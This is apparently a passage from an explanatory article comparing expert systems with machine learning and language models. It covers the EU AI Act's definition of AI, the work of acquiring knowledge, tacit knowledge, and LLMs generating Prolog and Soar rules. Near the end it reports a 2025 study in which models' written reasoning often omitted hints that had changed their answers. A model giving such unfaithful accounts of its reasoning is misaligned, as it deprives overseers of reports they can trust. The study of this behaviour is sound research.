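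These are tendencies, and a system's size can outweigh them. Each of XCON's thousands of rules was readable, but DEC's maintainers needed months of training to change them safely. SPIDeRR's weights came from data, but they are still easier to check than XCON's rules.

### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for AI systems do not apply to other software, so it has to distinguish the two. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may keep learning after its release, but does not have to.

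Villalobos-Quesada finds that most parts of this definition exclude very little. All software runs on machines, for example, and almost any output can influence something. Whether software meets the definition therefore depends on autonomy and inference, for which neither the Act nor the official guidance sets clear criteria. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites a commentator who considers inference the only characteristic that separates AI from classical software.

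*Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's website, seems both to exclude expert systems from the Act's definition of AI and to include them. It excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which sounds like any program whose rules came from specialists. But it includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches that infer from encoded knowledge", which sounds like the same programs.

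The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems as AI. One of the main examples is an early type of medical program that draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge encoded from experts, a description that fits INTERNIST-1. A program that takes a person's input and produces its own recommendation is also autonomous enough to qualify. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, in which a program carries out fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, such as searching a database for all customers who bought a certain product last month.

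On this reading, a program is AI if it reasons over rules and ordinary software if it only carries them out. The difference can be slight. The car program is probably ordinary software when written as nested tests and probably AI when written as three rules with an inference engine, although both versions give the same advice from the same knowledge.

Other passages in the guidelines make the boundary even less clear. The Commission excludes "classical heuristics", which it describes as experience-based methods that typically involve rules, and gives the example of a chess program that has not learned from data. But most rules in an expert system are also heuristics. The Commission also mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical expert systems it counts as AI.

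*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, objects that the guidelines contradict the recital. Under the recital, any system that learns, reasons or models goes beyond basic data processing. Under the guidelines, some optimisation methods can infer and still count as basic data processing, and long-established use may be a sign that a method belongs in that category. ICCL replies that a method's age should be irrelevant. The Commission does not apply the age test to expert systems, but it would count against them because their methods are about fifty years old.

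The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so the label matters mainly in sensitive uses. The Act lists decisions about who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk area, and governments have used rule-based programs for benefit claims since the 1980s. Whether the provider of such a program has to meet the high-risk duties could depend on whether the program reasons or merely calculates. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

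### The labour of acquiring knowledge

Most of the differences in the table follow from the first row. A machine-learning system needs examples, while an expert system usually needs a specialist's time. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* records how much time two projects took.

SACON advised engineers on how to set up a complicated program for analysing structures such as aircraft wings. Learning to use that program fully took about a year. For SACON's 170 rules, the expert spent about two months explaining the task and formulating the knowledge, and writing and testing the rules took about two more. That comes to roughly four hours a rule, not counting meetings, demonstrations or reports. CLOT, a program about bleeding disorders, took only about an hour a rule, and some 60 rules were completed in three days. But its knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no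 specialist had yet refined it.

Programs in daily use take far more work. XCON grew from about 700 rules to 3,500 over 50 person-years of development, which is most of a working week for each rule added. That figure includes correcting and replacing old rules as well as writing new ones, so it is a better guide to the total work than CLOT's three days.

Bennett and Engelmore describe three phases of the work. At first, the expert has never had to explain exactly what he or she does, and the knowledge engineer knows almost nothing about the field. They spend some weeks learning from each other, then choose a small part of the field and outline its main reasoning steps. Without that outline, the expert tends to produce "a confused and unusable web of facts".

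In the second phase they write most of the rules. The SACON team made its best progress when the knowledge engineer pretended to be the inference engine, chaining backward and asking the expert for each rule when it was needed. This also taught the expert how the program worked. In the last phase they add single rules for unusual cases.

Sometimes no single expert has all the knowledge a system needs. When Xerox built Pride, a system for designing the paper-handling parts of copiers, the developers found that the engineers specialised in different technologies and parts of the job. Some could produce plausible designs but not analyse whether they would work, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The project therefore kept two experts as advisers, one on design and one on analysis. Bobrow and colleagues report that in one test Pride found flaws in an engineer's design and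 proposed a new one that avoided them.

### Tacit knowledge

Interviews can be slow because the expert is busy or the subject is large. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words, which would be a more serious problem. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can "know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since few cyclists can explain how they keep their balance.

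Writers disagree about what makes such knowledge tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins held that physics could explain cycling completely, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to ride by the equations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, saw a deeper obstacle. In his view, no fixed set of rules can capture skilled action, because a person's actions continuously change the situation, which in turn changes what the person perceives and does next.

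Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, extends the argument to large language models (LLMs). It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a set of readable rules completely described what a language model does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Experience has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
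4. The rules therefore cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that no set of rules can capture.

The third step is the weak one, because experience covers only the expert systems that people have built, with at most some thousands of rules. The rule set in the first step would be a new expert system, probably far larger than any of these, and by assumption it would perform as well as the language model. The failures of smaller systems cannot show that it would be weaker.

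Cheng also argues that rules fail because of their structure, however many there are. His example is Cook Ding, an extraordinarily skilled butcher in an ancient Chinese story. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has already used. Cheng thinks if-then rules cannot express variables that all depend on one another in this way. This is a fair objection to listing every case separately, but engineers routinely use simultaneous equations to describe quantities that depend on one another, and a program can reason from them. Finding the right equations for a butcher's hand may still be impossible in practice.

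Even if some abilities cannot be written as rules, others can still be valuable. A microcomputer running about 150 rules did something useful when it correctly worked out whether Peter is a British citizen, as would a language model that did the same.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that rules have done poorly at tasks such as reading ordinary prose. DXplain, for instance, needed people to pick out the findings in each patient's notes.

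Many fields also depend on stated rules. A citizenship rule determines who is a citizen because Parliament enacted it, not because it describes somebody's skill. Similarly, computer parts fit together in certain ways because engineers designed them to. Nobody had written down many of the rules that R1 needed, but DEC's staff could state them when they looked at particular orders. Tacit judgement plays a smaller part in such fields, for example in deciding whether an applicant is of good character.

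The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore most useful for choosing tasks. Bobrow and colleagues warned in 1986 that a company's wish for "an expert who can make money on the stock market" did not mean that anyone could build one.

### Failure or absorption

The term "expert system" largely disappeared from business computing in the 1990s, and one explanation is that expert systems failed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a government-funded bubble that grew rapidly in the 1980s and burst late in the decade. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares that boom with the present one in language models and finds that busts harm research funding as well as the companies involved.

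Those who hold this view usually blame the technology as well as the hype. Hila (2024) points out in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people had to supply both the facts and the rules, and that the programs could not learn patterns from data as people do. Cheng thinks the programs captured only the shallowest layer of what experts know.

The other explanation is that expert systems succeeded and became ordinary software. Early builders used expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. As personal computers became powerful enough, the makers of expert-system tools moved to them. Large software suppliers such as SAP and Oracle later put rule engines into their business products, and companies used these engines for any rules that were complicated and changed often. Buyers no longer had a reason to call such software an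 expert system or to think of it as AI.

This process began during the boom. DEC found the Lisp version of OPS5 too slow for production, so it rewrote the language in Bliss, a conventional programming language, and kept the Lisp version for development. The oil-services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to interpret borehole measurements. Its first version contained 245 kilobytes of Lisp and worked with a separate 450-kilobyte Fortran program, so the expert system was already the smaller part of the software.

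The two accounts are compatible because they judge expert systems by different standards. Expert systems failed as a route to general intelligence and as a separate industry, but they lasted as a way of keeping changeable rules apart from the rest of a program. The second account can still make their survival sound more complete than it was, because businesses adopted the inference engine more readily than the work of acquiring expert knowledge. A rule engine that applies a shop's discounts or a bank's lending policy, for example, holds decisions the company has already made, so nobody has to spend months drawing out a specialist's judgement.

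### Language models as knowledge engineers

Language models are trained on much of what specialists have published, and using one avoids the expense of paying specialists for interviews. Several research groups have therefore tried replacing the expert or the knowledge engineer with a language model.

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) describes a program, first presented in July 2025, that questions a language model and stores the answers in Prolog. The user types a topic such as "Plato", and the program asks the model for related concepts and the relations between them. It turns each relation into a Prolog fact, for example that Plato founded the Academy, and then asks about each new concept in the same way. Human experts can read and correct the resulting file.

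The researchers tested its accuracy by generating knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, and checking ten random lines from each against reference works. Of the 250 lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 99.2 per cent were right. GPT-4.1 made one error, giving it an accuracy of 99.6 per cent.

The researchers also automatically checked 76 of GPT-4.1's facts against Wikidata, a public database, which confirmed only 36. They inspected the 26 apparent contradictions and found that faulty matching had caused 24. For instance, the checker had looked up the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play, and so rejected Shakespeare as the author. Counting those 24 as correct gives 60 out of 62, or 96.8 per cent, but this leaves out 14 facts that the checker could not settle.

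With this method, a search that asks for 30 concepts and then follows up each one takes about two minutes, costs 35 cents and yields about 900 facts. Going two levels deeper would yield about 750,000 facts for $325. If one line in 250 were still wrong at that depth, the file would contain 3,000 scattered errors. The bottleneck would move from writing the knowledge to checking it, because an expert who spent a minute on each fact would need 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, to find the errors.

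Most of these facts also belong in an encyclopedia. Knowing that Plato founded the Academy, for example, does not make anyone an expert on Plato. The researchers did not test whether their knowledge bases could solve a problem that normally needs a specialist. They loaded another 25 files into Prolog without errors, but the only query they ran was for any one concept.

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set a harder test, in which the rules had to solve problems. They used Soar, a long-running research system that models human thinking and stores its knowledge as production rules. Their 100 problems were water-measuring puzzles. For example, to get one litre using a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, you can fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, refill the small jug and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

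One language model, the generator, writes Soar rules from a description of the puzzle, and Soar runs them. A second model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the generator writes another version. Both models can search a collection of Soar manuals and examples, to which the system adds its best rules so far.

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved (of 100) | Hard puzzles solved (of 30) | Average steps on solved puzzles |
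|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by hand | 84 | 14 | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no example | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55 | 6 | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66 | 14 | 20,670 |
| Full system with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 23 | 14 |
| Full system with a Qwen model | 91 | 26 | 16 |

The best possible average over all 100 puzzles was about eight steps. The single example given to the models was the handwritten rule set itself, so a model that adapted it correctly to each puzzle would have solved about 84, but neither model did. Running the rules and criticising the results accounted for most of the difference. Without the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points.

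The large drop in the number of steps is easier to explain, because the handwritten rules listed the legal moves but gave almost no guidance on choosing between them. Soar therefore tried moves until it happened on the answer or reached the limit of 500,000 steps. For one hard puzzle, the system's 17th attempt included rules to avoid returning to an earlier position and to prefer any move that would reach the goal at once. A human programmer would probably have thought of both, but the study did not compare the system's rules with carefully written human ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are much tidier than real problems, that the repeated attempts are expensive, and that the rules do not improve steadily with each attempt.

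Language models have also been used to write the inference engine. In *Building Thoroughly Tested Semantic Rule Engines in the Age of GenAI*, Hochstenbach, De Roo and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 1,000 tests for engines that run Notation3, a language for stating facts and rules on the web. Three existing engines failed to follow the language's specification in places, while Eyeling, a new engine the team developed with a language model, passed every test. The team wrote the tests and Eyeling side by side, which gave it an advantage over engines whose builders had never seen the tests. The tests could check the engines against a published specification, but no such specification exists for an expert's judgement.

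### Rule traces and stated reasoning

An expert system explains a conclusion from its record of the rules it used, but a language model's account of its own method can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was for the addition. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

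A language model's explanation can still be more helpful than the car program's. The model can describe why a flat battery stops an engine from cranking, which the car program cannot, and can rephrase its explanation if the driver is confused. The driver can check that explanation against a manual, but it may not reflect how the model arrived at its advice.

Hila makes a related distinction between passing on reliable information and having reasons for it. Hila argues that language models only pass on reliable information, because other people established the reasons beforehand, and that users who rely on the models may stop trying to understand those reasons. The argument is philosophical, and Hila does not measure the effect on users. The argument also applies to MYCIN, whose rules mostly left out the specialists' reasons.

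A program that combines an expert system with machine learning gives a dependable trace of only part of its work. In November 2026, Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* described a system under development for inspecting welds. A neural network, a type of trained model, will look for defects in pictures of the weld. If it finds porosity (small holes in the metal), the system will use stored engineering rules to identify a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a change for the welder to check. The welder will be able to read every step from the porosity to the electrode's speed, but those steps do not explain why the network detected porosity. If the network mistook a shadow for a hole, the system will give a cause for a defect that does not exist.
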